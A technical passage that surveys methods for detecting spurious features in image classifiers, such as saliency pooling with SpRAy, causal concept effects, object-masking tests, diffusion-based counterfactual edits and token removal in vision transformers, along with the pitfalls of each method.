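The variety of sign shapes mattered too. When the researchers trained other networks on signs of only one shape, such as round or triangular, the share on the sign rose by 0.027 to 0.080 with Kernel SHAP, more than the backgrounds had changed it. Their explanation is that a network can use a sign's outline to narrow down the options, which requires comparing the sign with what lies just outside it. The outline doesn't help when all the signs are the same shape. However, the single-shape networks also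 had only 25 classes to learn instead of 82, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of shape.

Background importance also gave little indication of performance. Networks trained with realistic backgrounds did slightly better than the other networks on new images with realistic backgrounds. On random backgrounds, they were less than 0.1 percentage points less accurate, so the reliance that the share was supposed to reveal had barely reduced accuracy. But all of the networks were at least 99% accurate, so the experiment can't show how the measure behaves when a classifier depends heavily on the background.

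*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) found the opposite mismatch in photographs. It added noise to either the object or the background to measure how much more sensitive each classifier was to the object. The classifiers differed widely on this measure, but their Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object to a similar extent. The maps varied more between classes, and sorting images by the contrast between object and background saliency turned up ships and birds with bright, spurious backgrounds. An investigator could use this contrast to choose which images to inspect, even if it can't rank classifiers by their reliance on the object.

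### Pooling many maps

A spurious feature may occur in only a small share of images, so an investigator who looks at heatmaps one by one could easily miss it. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups. Each group should correspond to a different way the classifier reaches its decision.

SpRAy normally starts from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a saliency method that divides the output score among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer. SpRAy then measures the similarity between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example with

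$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Each heatmap keeps its links to its nearest neighbours only. These similarities form a matrix $S$, and the row totals form a diagonal matrix $D$. From them the software computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$ and takes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each heatmap a short list of coordinates. If the heatmaps fell into two groups with no similarity between them, all the members of a group would have the same coordinates. Real groups are less distinct, so an ordinary clustering program finds them, and a person looks at examples from each to decide what the classifier was using.

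This worked when Delzer and Bender coloured half of the images of the handwritten digit 0 red and left all other digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clear clusters, one for images that the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. Besides pixel heatmaps, SpRAy can cluster relevance scores from deeper layers, where the network may represent two features separately even though they overlap in the image. This could help with features that cover the whole image, such as a colour cast.

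SpRAy was less dependable in harder conditions. Delzer and Bender used it to sort images into groups by class and spurious feature, because several methods for repairing a classifier need these group labels. Their data were scarce, and very few images broke the spurious correlation. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. A red digit, by comparison, is about as simple as a spurious feature can be. Complex features and severe imbalance are common in medicine, where investigators would most like to avoid labelling images by hand.

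Pooling also can't correct a bias that all of the maps share. Clark and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the strongest common pattern across the maps of all their watermarked test images. The watermark stood out in that pattern for every saliency method, including the two versions of LRP with settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to find the copyright tag on the horse photographs. It stood out just as clearly for networks trained in the balanced setting, where the watermark was useless for telling cats from dogs. A cluster of heatmaps with a bright watermark may therefore show only which images have a watermark.

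## How do image-editing methods test whether a classifier relies on a feature?

A single comparison between an image and its edited copy is weak evidence about how a classifier behaves in general, so Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined an average over many of them:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

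Here $f(I)$ is the output for image $I$, such as the probability of one class, and $C$ is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The term $do(C=1)$, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that somebody puts the concept into the image and leaves everything else as it was. Dropping the *do* gives a different quantity, which compares images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't:

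$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid C=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid C=0\big]$$

The second number shows only that the output varies with the concept. The first measures reliance.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training a network to label computer-drawn images of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would give "horizontal" an average probability of 0.6 on red bars and 0.4 on green ones, a difference of 0.2. The measured difference was 0.21, but recolouring the bars and changing nothing else had an average effect of 0.00. In another training set, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red. There, the difference between red and green bars was 1.00, and recolouring had an effect of 0.58.

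TCAV, which ranks concepts without editing images, gave colour a score of 0.76 in the first case and 1.00 in the second. TCAV does not measure the size of an effect, so the score of 1.00 is consistent with an effect of 0.58. But the network did not use colour in the first case, so the score of 0.76 would mislead an investigator.

The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as day and night. The effect also depends on how the concept is added to the image. A classifier may respond differently to street scenes with the same cut-out car pasted onto each one than to photographs of those streets with a car parked in them.

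### What an average and a flip count leave out

Suppose an investigator removes a feature from three images and records the probability of the predicted class each time.

| Image | With the feature | Without it | Drop | Crosses 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | No |

The mean effect is 0.20, and one prediction in three crosses 0.5, but no image changed by close to 0.20. The same mean could come from a classifier that depends on the feature slightly in every image or from one that depends on it heavily in a few. Effects in opposite directions also cancel. If the feature raises the probability by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the mean is zero even though the classifier uses the feature in every image.

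The flip count avoids the cancelling but leaves out the second image. It would also leave out a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 but include one from 0.51 to 0.49. Neither summary explains the zero for the third image. The classifier may not use the feature there, or something else in the picture may be enough for the prediction, as with two identical tokens on one X-ray.

Probabilities also distort the size of an effect. With two classes, the difference between the class scores equals the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces this difference by 2.4, and one that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.40 reduces it by 2.6. The effects on the scores are nearly equal, but the second drop in probability is more than five times as large. An investigator who reports only the mean change in probability will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of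 features in images that the classifier classifies with high confidence.

### Editing a feature that the user has named

Recolouring a bar is simple because a program drew it. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder condenses a picture into a short code, and its decoder redraws it from the code, the class label and a concept label. Switching the concept label while keeping the other two inputs fixed should change only the concept in the redrawn picture.

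The team used the generator in two ways. The first was to generate two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's outputs on them. The second was to encode a real photograph, decode it with the concept label switched, and compare the classifier's outputs on the original and the edited version.

To check the estimates, they pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, where they could measure its true effect directly. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers in the training data had the object, its true effect on the "bathroom" prediction was 0.694. Comparing pairs of generated pictures gave an estimate of 0.651, while comparing redrawn pictures with the originals gave 0.345. They had chosen bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the object's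 true effect was zero, so a strong correlation in the training data did not guarantee that the networks relied on the object.

The generator was also used on faces, where the true effect is unknown. One classifier was trained to tell men from women on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore eyeglasses. For one face with glasses, it gave "woman" a probability of 0.88. After the generator removed the glasses, the probability was 0.40, an effect of 0.48. For another face and a classifier trained on a 60–40 split, the probability went from 0.94 to 0.92. Goyal and colleagues recommend checking the generator by also estimating the effect of a meaningless dummy concept, which was 0.003 in their test with coloured digits.

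In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) edited images without a generator. They used COCO, a public collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. For a pair such as tennis racket and person, their method, SPIRE, takes the photographs that contain both, covers the people with grey boxes that leave the racket visible, and counts how often the classifier's prediction about the racket changes. This is the flip count from the example above. For a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the prediction changed 63% of the time.

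In unedited photographs, the network also detected a larger share of the rackets when people were present (86.6%) than when they were absent (41.2%). People appear in 99% of COCO's racket photographs and in 54% of all its photographs, so relying on people usually helps the network detect rackets in that dataset.

Plumb and colleagues then ran the test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 for which hiding the second object changed the answer about the first at least 40% of the time. A person still has to decide which of these patterns are spurious. Some are unsurprising because the two objects tend to appear together, such as forks and dining tables or frisbees and dogs. Toothbrushes and people show no such correlation, and cats are rarer than usual in photographs with ties:

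| Object to detect | Object hidden | Hidden object's share of all photographs | Its share of photographs with the first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% |
| Dog | Sheep | 1% | 3% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

The presence of a person therefore does not help to predict a toothbrush. The network may have learned something narrower, such as a hand near a mouth, which the box also covers. Or the box itself may have caused some of the changes, since a person can fill much of a photograph. The team found the opposite mismatch when it built training sets with correlations it chose. For 5 of 13 pairs, the networks made little or no use of the second object even when it almost perfectly predicted the first.

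Some of the 29 rates are probably imprecise, because a pair could qualify for testing with as few as 25 training photographs containing both objects. A rate of 40% measured on 25 photographs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Picking the highest of 2,700 rates also favours pairs whose measured rates were too high by chance. However, the researchers verified the patterns separately, and the accuracy figures support the racket result.

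The researchers' saliency example is one photograph of a person with a racket. When they removed the person, the network no longer detected the racket, and when they removed only the racket, it still reported one. The gradient map could not have shown this because it describes only the effects of tiny changes to the image, and a viewer might conclude from it that the network wasn't relying on the person.

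Retraining gave further evidence that the patterns were real. In a separate experiment, a network sorted photographs into "runway" and "street", and hiding the aeroplanes behind grey boxes changed 50.7% of its answers on runways. The team retrained it on a mixture of original and edited photographs in which aeroplanes no longer predicted the label. The accuracy gap between runways with and without aeroplanes then shrank by 82% on unedited photographs. If the grey boxes had caused all of the changed answers, breaking the link between aeroplanes and runways should not have reduced the gap this much.

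### Varying the edit by degrees

SPIRE compares a classifier's predictions with an object present and with it hidden. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) argue that comparing only two states can miss how predictions change between them. For example, a classifier that estimates age may predict an older age as a young person's brown hair turns grey, then a younger one again as the grey turns to white, because young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would suggest that hair colour does not matter.

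They use an image editor that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". The editor is a diffusion model, a generator that produces a picture by removing noise from it step by step. At each step, its network estimates the noise twice, once with the instruction $c$ and once with a blank instruction $\varnothing$, and a setting $s$ exaggerates the difference:

$$\bar e(z_t,c) = e(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(e(z_t,c) - e(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

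Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$ and $e$ is the noise estimate. Raising $s$ makes the editor follow the instruction more strongly, so a series of settings produces a series of pictures in which the fur gradually darkens. The investigator runs the classifier $F$ on every picture $I_x$ in the series $X$ and averages the steepness of the response:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X F|\big] = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big|\nabla_x F(I_x)\big|$$

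Suppose a classifier's probability of "young" is 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for five evenly spaced hair colours. Comparing only the first and last gives a difference of zero. The slopes, estimated from neighbouring values, are −0.3, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the score, which is their average size, is 0.24. With only two pictures, the score is the absolute difference between the outputs. The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* uses this to connect the score with the Causal Concept Effect, and compares the gradual version to testing several doses of a drug instead of one.

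Random jitter in the outputs also produces steep slopes, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs into 10,000 random orders, recompute the score each time, and call the original score significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme. A smooth response usually has smaller steps than its shuffled versions, so the test detects whether the output changes smoothly as the edit progresses, largely regardless of the size of the change. It cannot separate the effect of the named feature from that of anything else the editor changes at the same gradual rate.

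The main experiment used three networks trained to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. Each biased network correctly classified more than 92% of test images with its own colour pattern but fewer than half of those with the opposite pattern, which showed that it relied on fur colour. When the image-editing method gradually blackened the fur of a light-coloured dog, each biased network switched its prediction to the animal that had dark fur in its training data, while the ordinary network's prediction stayed the same.

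The scores for this dog, however, were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. An investigator would have had trouble telling the networks apart from these scores alone. Darkening the background gave scores of 0.0006 or less and changed no predictions, but the scores still passed the significance test for all three networks. Mean scores separated the networks better. When the editor lightened all the dark cats in the test set, the means were 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

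Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and saliency maps predicted whether an edit would change the classifier's output. For the biased networks, the score was right for 84.3% and 82.2% of images, while the best saliency method was right for 67.7%. The comparison favored the score because it summarizes the classifier's outputs on the edited images, which already show whether the output changed.

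Researchers can also edit images without a generator. Coloured patches stuck to the skin are common in photographs of harmless moles but rare in photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer. Penzel and Denzler blended patches into melanoma photographs at increasing opacity. The scores were 0.0021 to 0.0053 for four networks trained on data in which half of the harmless moles had patches, and 0.0006 or less for networks trained without patches. As the patch became opaque, one of the biased networks changed its prediction from melanoma to harmless.

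In another experiment, the researchers rotated toy animals on a turntable in front of a camera instead of editing images. They tested CLIP, a widely used network that compares images with written descriptions. CLIP matched an animal to its correct name most strongly when the animal stood side-on and most weakly when it faced towards or away from the camera. Moving the object itself avoids most doubts about what else an edit changed, but few spurious features can be tested on a turntable.

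All of these tests can check whether a classifier relies on a feature that somebody already suspects, but they cannot discover an unknown one. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining their method with an exploratory one. SPIRE partly addresses it by testing a long list of object pairs, so it can find an unsuspected pair such as dogs and sheep. It would still miss features that COCO's annotators never outlined, such as a watermark or a colour cast.

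### Searching for a change that flips the prediction

Alternatively, the user can specify a new prediction and have an algorithm, such as the DiffChest generator for chest X-rays, search for a change to the image that produces it. The user then looks at what the algorithm altered. In principle, this can reveal a feature that nobody had thought of, if the user recognises it.

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from an image $x_0$ and look for the nearby image to which the classifier gives the highest probability of a target class $k$:

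$$\max_x\ \log \hat p_f(k\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le\epsilon,\quad x\in[0,1]^n$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the image has changed, $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and the last condition keeps all $n$ pixel values within the valid range for an image.

For an ordinary classifier, the solution to this problem is an adversarial example. The mathematics is the same as for a deliberate attack and doesn't require the change to be visible. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of about 0.01 in size, and the algorithm shifts each number by 0.004, roughly one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction raises the score. Each shift adds only 0.00004, but together they add about 6, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 400. A person would see no difference between the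 two pictures, and so would learn nothing about spurious features from them.

Boreiko and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network design. On the ordinary version, the search reached high confidence without any meaningful visible change to the image. They avoid this by explaining the adversarially trained version, for which the algorithm has to add something that resembles the target class or something the classifier has learned to associate with it.

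The choice of distance decides where the paint goes. They measure it as

$$d(x,x_0) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

An edit that changes one number by 1 has a length of 1 for any $p$. With $p=2$, an edit that changes 100 numbers by 0.1 each also has a length of 1. Spreading a change thinly therefore doesn't make the edit longer, and the algorithm tends to alter the background as well as the object. With $p=1$, the second edit has a length of 10, so the algorithm concentrates on a few pixels and gives them garish colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose $p=1.5$, for which the second edit has a length of about 2.2.

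Eighteen machine-learning researchers reviewed 94 sets of results. They judged 38.2% of the pictures made with $p=1.5$ to be realistic, compared with 33.8% for $p=2$ and 23.5% for $p=1$, so even the best setting usually produced an unrealistic picture. The larger drawback is that the explanation applies to the robust classifier, which classified only 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly. An ordinary network of the same design reached 76.0% and may have learned different features.

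### Keeping the search realistic with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can keep the picture realistic, so that the search works on ordinary classifiers too. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts the starting noise and the numerical codes that represent the text prompt, instead of adjusting pixels directly. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, turns these inputs into a picture. If it adds no fresh noise during generation, the inputs fully determine the picture, so the software can pass the gradient of the classifier's output back through the whole process. The search can't easily produce invisible pixel patterns, because Stable Diffusion mostly makes pictures that resemble its training photographs.

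In a simplified form, the quantity to maximise is

$$\log p_f(y\mid x) - w\,\big\lVert (1-S)\odot(x-\hat x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat x$ is the original photograph, $y$ is the target class and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The mask $S$ is 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the algorithm pays for changes to the background and may redraw the object freely. Participants in a user study preferred the results to those of an earlier diffusion method in 59.5% of cases and preferred the earlier method in 18.1%.

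This penalty affects which features the search can find. It helps when turning one dog breed into another, but it discourages the changes that would expose a spurious background. To examine suspected spurious features, Augustin and colleagues therefore reversed the mask, protecting the object and letting the background change. They also maximised or minimised the activation of a single internal unit of the classifier instead of a class probability.

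The generator may also add its own associations. To change the class, the procedure first swaps the class name in the prompt, before the classifier has any influence. If Stable Diffusion tends to draw crabs on sand, sand could appear in the first edited image whether or not the classifier uses it. Boreiko and colleagues had already given this as a reason to work directly with pixels, where no second model can influence the explanation.

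DiG-IN needs the classifier's gradients, which the owner of a commercial or hospital system may not share. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2024), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, use only its predictions. Their method, TIME, first learns a text code for the general look of the dataset. It then learns one code for each class from the images that the classifier assigns to that class. To explain a prediction, it works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would generate it under the code of the current class, and regenerates the picture with the code of the target class. At each step it steers towards the target code $C_i$ and away from the current code $C_j$:

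$$\epsilon^c(x_t) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,C_i) - w\,\epsilon(x_t,C_j)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the generator's noise estimate and $w$ is the strength of the steering.

The edits changed the prediction for 97.1% of faces when the target was smiling or not smiling, and for 89.9% when it was age. But the classifier may not have relied on everything that changed, because TIME learns each class code from whatever the images in that class have in common. If most of the people whom a classifier labels "old" wear glasses, the code may include glasses even if the classifier ignores them. The regenerated face would then have wrinkles and glasses, the prediction would flip because of the wrinkles, and a user might attribute the change to the glasses. The *do* in Goyal's definition was meant to prevent this confusion between features that vary with the output and features the classifier relies on.

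TIME also changes many parts of an image at once. After the age edits, a face-verification program matched the edited face to the original person only 79.3% of the time. On driving scenes, where the classifier chose between stopping and moving forward, TIME altered most of the picture and flipped 81.8% of the predictions. In one scene, the red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared. Either change could have caused the switch from "stop" to "move", and a user would have to edit them separately to find out. Jeanneret and colleagues tested only faces and driving scenes, so their results do not cover spurious features in ImageNet classifiers.

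### Spurious features found in ImageNet classifiers

The search with a robust classifier produced the clearest discovery. When Boreiko and colleagues chose "granny smith", the green apple, as the target class, marks resembling text kept appearing in the pictures. Almost none of the training photographs of these apples contained ordinary text, so the team suspected watermarks. They checked the 1,300 training photographs and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto.

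They then tested the suspicion with a named edit. They added the agency's watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of "granny smith" predictions that were correct:

| Classifier | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained on a much larger collection | 90.3% | 68.3% |

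The second step extends the finding to two ordinary classifiers that the search had not examined. The effect is real but small in absolute terms. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set containing 30 granny smith photographs. If that number is right, the ordinary ResNet-50's false alarms rose from 3 to 22 in a test set covering 1,000 classes, so the watermark alone rarely produced a granny smith prediction. That network's overall accuracy fell further, from 76.0% to 62.3%, but Boreiko and colleagues attribute this to lines in the watermark that resemble other classes, such as safety pins.

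The same search uncovered a feature of the class "white shark". Editing a photograph of a coral reef toward "tiger shark" produced a shark, but editing it toward "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver. Together, the grid and these photographs are good evidence that the classifier relies on the cage. The search needed no photograph of a white shark, whereas a saliency map can highlight a cage only if the image contains one. Pasting cages into other pictures would test the classifier's reliance on them directly, as with the watermark.

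DiG-IN mostly confirmed features that earlier work had flagged. Singla and Feizi's crowd workers had labelled one feature as spurious for "fiddler crab" and another for "prairie chicken". Maximising the fiddler crab feature added sand around the crab, and minimising it removed the sand. Changing the prairie chicken feature had the same effect on dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in their class changed greatly. For "great white shark", DiG-IN started from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and maximised a feature that Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues had identified. This changed the surface of the water without adding a shark, and the classifier predicted "great white shark" for both images.

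To find new errors, Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures where CLIP gave an ImageNet class a high probability and a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, gave it a low one. CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon", and stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". The team found real pictures on the web that caused the same errors, so the errors were not limited to generated images. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP misclassified 14% of the viaducts as steel arch bridges.

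These errors probably have a different cause from those involving the watermark. CLIP compared each picture with the text of the class name rather than learning the ImageNet classes from labelled examples, so a picture that matched part of the name could score highly. An investigator who checked only which features appear with which labels in ImageNet's training photographs would have had no reason to suspect the wooden table.

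## Can the edit itself cause the change in the prediction?

The two images in an editing test nearly always differ in some way that the investigator did not intend. A grey box has straight edges and a flat interior, which are rare in photographs. A generator leaves its own fine texture on whatever it redraws, and an instruction to edit one feature may also change another. A classifier that ignores the feature being tested could respond to any of these differences, and the result would look like evidence that it relies on the feature. For example, SPIRE hid people with grey boxes, and the boxes themselves may explain some of the classifier's changed answers about toothbrushes.

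Testing more images doesn't help if they all contain the same artefact, because averaging removes only random errors. An artefact can also hide a model's reliance on the edited feature by pushing the output back towards its original value.

### What blacked-out patches do to a convolutional network

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much masking part of an image distorts a model's prediction. They call this effect missingness bias, because the mask is meant to represent missing information but itself influences the prediction. They cut each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the squares in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient. They compared a ResNet-50, for which they painted the squares black, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer that can process an image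 with the squares left out.

One example uses a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever squares the team blacked out, the ResNet-50's prediction changed from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". A picture covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword. With the same regions removed, the transformer predicted "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

The same thing happened across the whole set. Let $p_c$ be the share of images that a network assigns to class $c$. The entropy of these shares,

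$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

is highest when the network predicts all classes equally often, which is roughly what an accurate network does on ImageNet. As the black squares multiplied, the ResNet-50's entropy fell sharply, and its predictions piled up on a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes.

The ResNet-50 also changed its prediction quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least salient squares first. That result alone would be weak evidence of bias, because the ranking came from a ResNet-50's saliency map, and such maps are an uncertain guide to what a network uses. The wrong predictions are stronger evidence, because lost information might explain why a network confuses a flatworm with a slug, but not why it confuses one with a maze. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges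 words by meaning, to measure how closely the new predictions were related to the original ones. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet-50's new predictions had little connection to its original ones.

The team also tried filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, but the results were much the same. Blurring the squares reduced the bias without removing it. Blurring also doesn't fully remove a feature, since people could still roughly identify photographs that were blurred all over. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones. The bias also appeared in three other convolutional designs and in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the robust networks used in some counterfactual searches can have it too.

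Another experiment closely resembles SPIRE. The team trained networks to list the objects in photographs from COCO, which SPIRE also used, and then removed the people from 21,634 photographs, leaving any region inside another object's bounding box. The ResNet-50's list of the remaining objects changed more than the transformer's. Missingness bias could explain this, but so could the ResNet-50 relying more on people to recognise the objects around them.

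### What masking does to LIME

LIME depends entirely on greyed-out patches. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different mask colours and checked whether it picked out the same patches each time. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Two lists of 20 patches drawn at random from 196 would share about two, for a similarity of about 0.05. For the ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly more than random lists did. An investigator might therefore suspect the snow or the wolf's ear depending on an arbitrary choice of mask colour.

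They also removed the top-ranked patches to see how quickly the prediction changed. If an explanation has found the important patches, removing them should change the prediction sooner than removing random ones. They compared a random ranking with LIME's rankings for three networks: the one being tested, a second network of the same design, and a network of the other design. On the ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the ranking from the network's own explanation changed them soonest, followed by the ranking from the second network of the same design.

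This second test doesn't show that LIME's ranking for the ResNet-50 was worthless. The test also works by masking, and if almost any set of black squares changes the prediction, it can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against LIME because it doesn't depend on this test.

Retraining supports this reading. When the team trained a new ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, its own LIME explanation beat the other three. The new network had learned to treat black squares as uninformative. But it may also have learned to use different features from the network under investigation. A hospital therefore can't test a retrained network to find out whether its original classifier relies on a metal token.

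### Removing patches instead of covering them

A convolutional network slides its pattern detectors over a complete rectangle of pixels, so something has to fill every gap. A vision transformer starts by turning each square into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the square's position. Its layers then update each token $i$ with a weighted average over all the tokens present:

$$\text{update}_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})\,v_j}{\sum_j \exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

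The network computes the lists $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The sums can be computed for 150 tokens as well as for 196. Leaving out a square's token before the first layer therefore removes the square without adding black pixels to the calculation.

The position codes still reveal where the gaps are, so a transformer could respond to the pattern of gaps. Jain and colleagues found little sign of this. When they removed tokens, a transformer trained with half of its tokens missing behaved much like an ordinary one, whereas the ordinary and retrained ResNets differed greatly. Part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself, since ViT-S showed much less bias than the ResNet-50 even with black squares. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

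Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned this into a test for spurious features. For an image that the network classifies correctly, they remove one token at a time and record the fall in the probability of the correct class:

$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

They then compare tokens inside the object's bounding box with those outside it. One index divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the other does the same with the largest influence in each area:

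$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of }\Delta_k\text{ outside}}{\text{mean of }\Delta_k\text{ inside}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{max of }\Delta_k\text{ outside}}{\text{max of }\Delta_k\text{ inside}}$$

Kang and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious feature, but the two indices can disagree. Suppose the box covers 40 of the 196 tokens, with an average influence of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.02. A single token outside the box shows a watermark and has an influence of 0.08, and the other 155 tokens outside it have none. The average index is $(0.08/156)/0.004 = 0.13$, well below 1, while the maximum index is $0.08/0.02 = 4$.

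In experiments on ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that transformers of the same design relied on features outside the box to very different degrees, depending on how they were trained. In some classes, several networks relied strongly on these features for many images, often because of watermarks or backgrounds.

The method avoids the black square, but it still has the weaknesses of removing one thing at a time. If snow fills 100 tokens, removing one leaves 99, so every influence could be close to zero even in a network that depends on snow. A watermark printed across the animal falls inside the box, so it counts as part of the object. A network that compares an object's outline with its surroundings depends on the tokens just outside the box, even if it recognises the object by its shape. Dropping tokens also cannot test a change of colour, because removing a token removes everything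 in its square.

### Editors that change more than the instruction asks

Generative editors also avoid the black square, by drawing something plausible in its place, but they seldom change only that region. In *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), who work on locating the altered parts of edited pictures, asked three current editors (Gemini, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2) to replace a red bus in a photograph with a yellow taxi and keep the scene realistic and consistent. When they subtracted the original from the results, they found that pixels had changed well outside the bus. The editors had altered such things as the viewpoint, textures, lighting, shadows and reflections.

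These are only a few published examples, and Lee and colleagues were not testing an object classifier. They also resized each edited picture to the original resolution before subtracting, which by itself produces small differences along edges. The examples therefore show that image editors from 2026 make off-target changes, but not how often they do so or how often those changes alter a prediction.

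Some of these changes probably don't matter. In the earlier example of an adversarial change, 150,528 tiny shifts, each changing the score by 0.00004, together moved it by about 6. If the shifts have random signs, most of them cancel, and the typical total change is only $0.00004 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.016$. Random noise in the background is therefore unlikely to explain a large effect. New lighting or a new road texture could explain one, because neighbouring pixels change together and a classifier may well have learned to use the pattern.

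An investigator can give some editors a mask and ask them to change only what lies inside it. Lee and colleagues explain why this is not a complete solution. Many diffusion models compress the picture into a code, alter the code and expand it again, which can leave traces outside the mask too. The investigator can paste the original pixels back:

$$x'' = M\odot x' + (1-M)\odot x$$

where $x$ is the original, $x'$ the edited picture and $M$ a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. This undoes every change outside the mask. It may also leave a visible seam around the taxi, and the taxi will still have the shadow of a bus.

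### Whether grey hair should stay fixed when age changes

It isn't obvious what "everything else" should include in the case of the shadow, and the same difficulty arises with faces. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to label celebrities as young or old and used StarGAN, an image generator, to redraw faces according to a list of concepts. They warn that if the list contains only age, the generator may learn to add grey hair as well, since the two go together in its training photographs. An investigator would then attribute the effect of the hair to age. If the list contains both, training encourages the generator to keep them apart, because it checks each concept separately.

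This is a particular problem for spurious features, because investigators often train the generator on the same photographs as the classifier. Suppose glasses tend to appear with dark backgrounds in those photographs, and the list includes only glasses. The generator may learn to darken the background whenever it adds glasses. If the classifier learned to use dark backgrounds, the edit will change its prediction, and investigators will wrongly attribute the change to the glasses.

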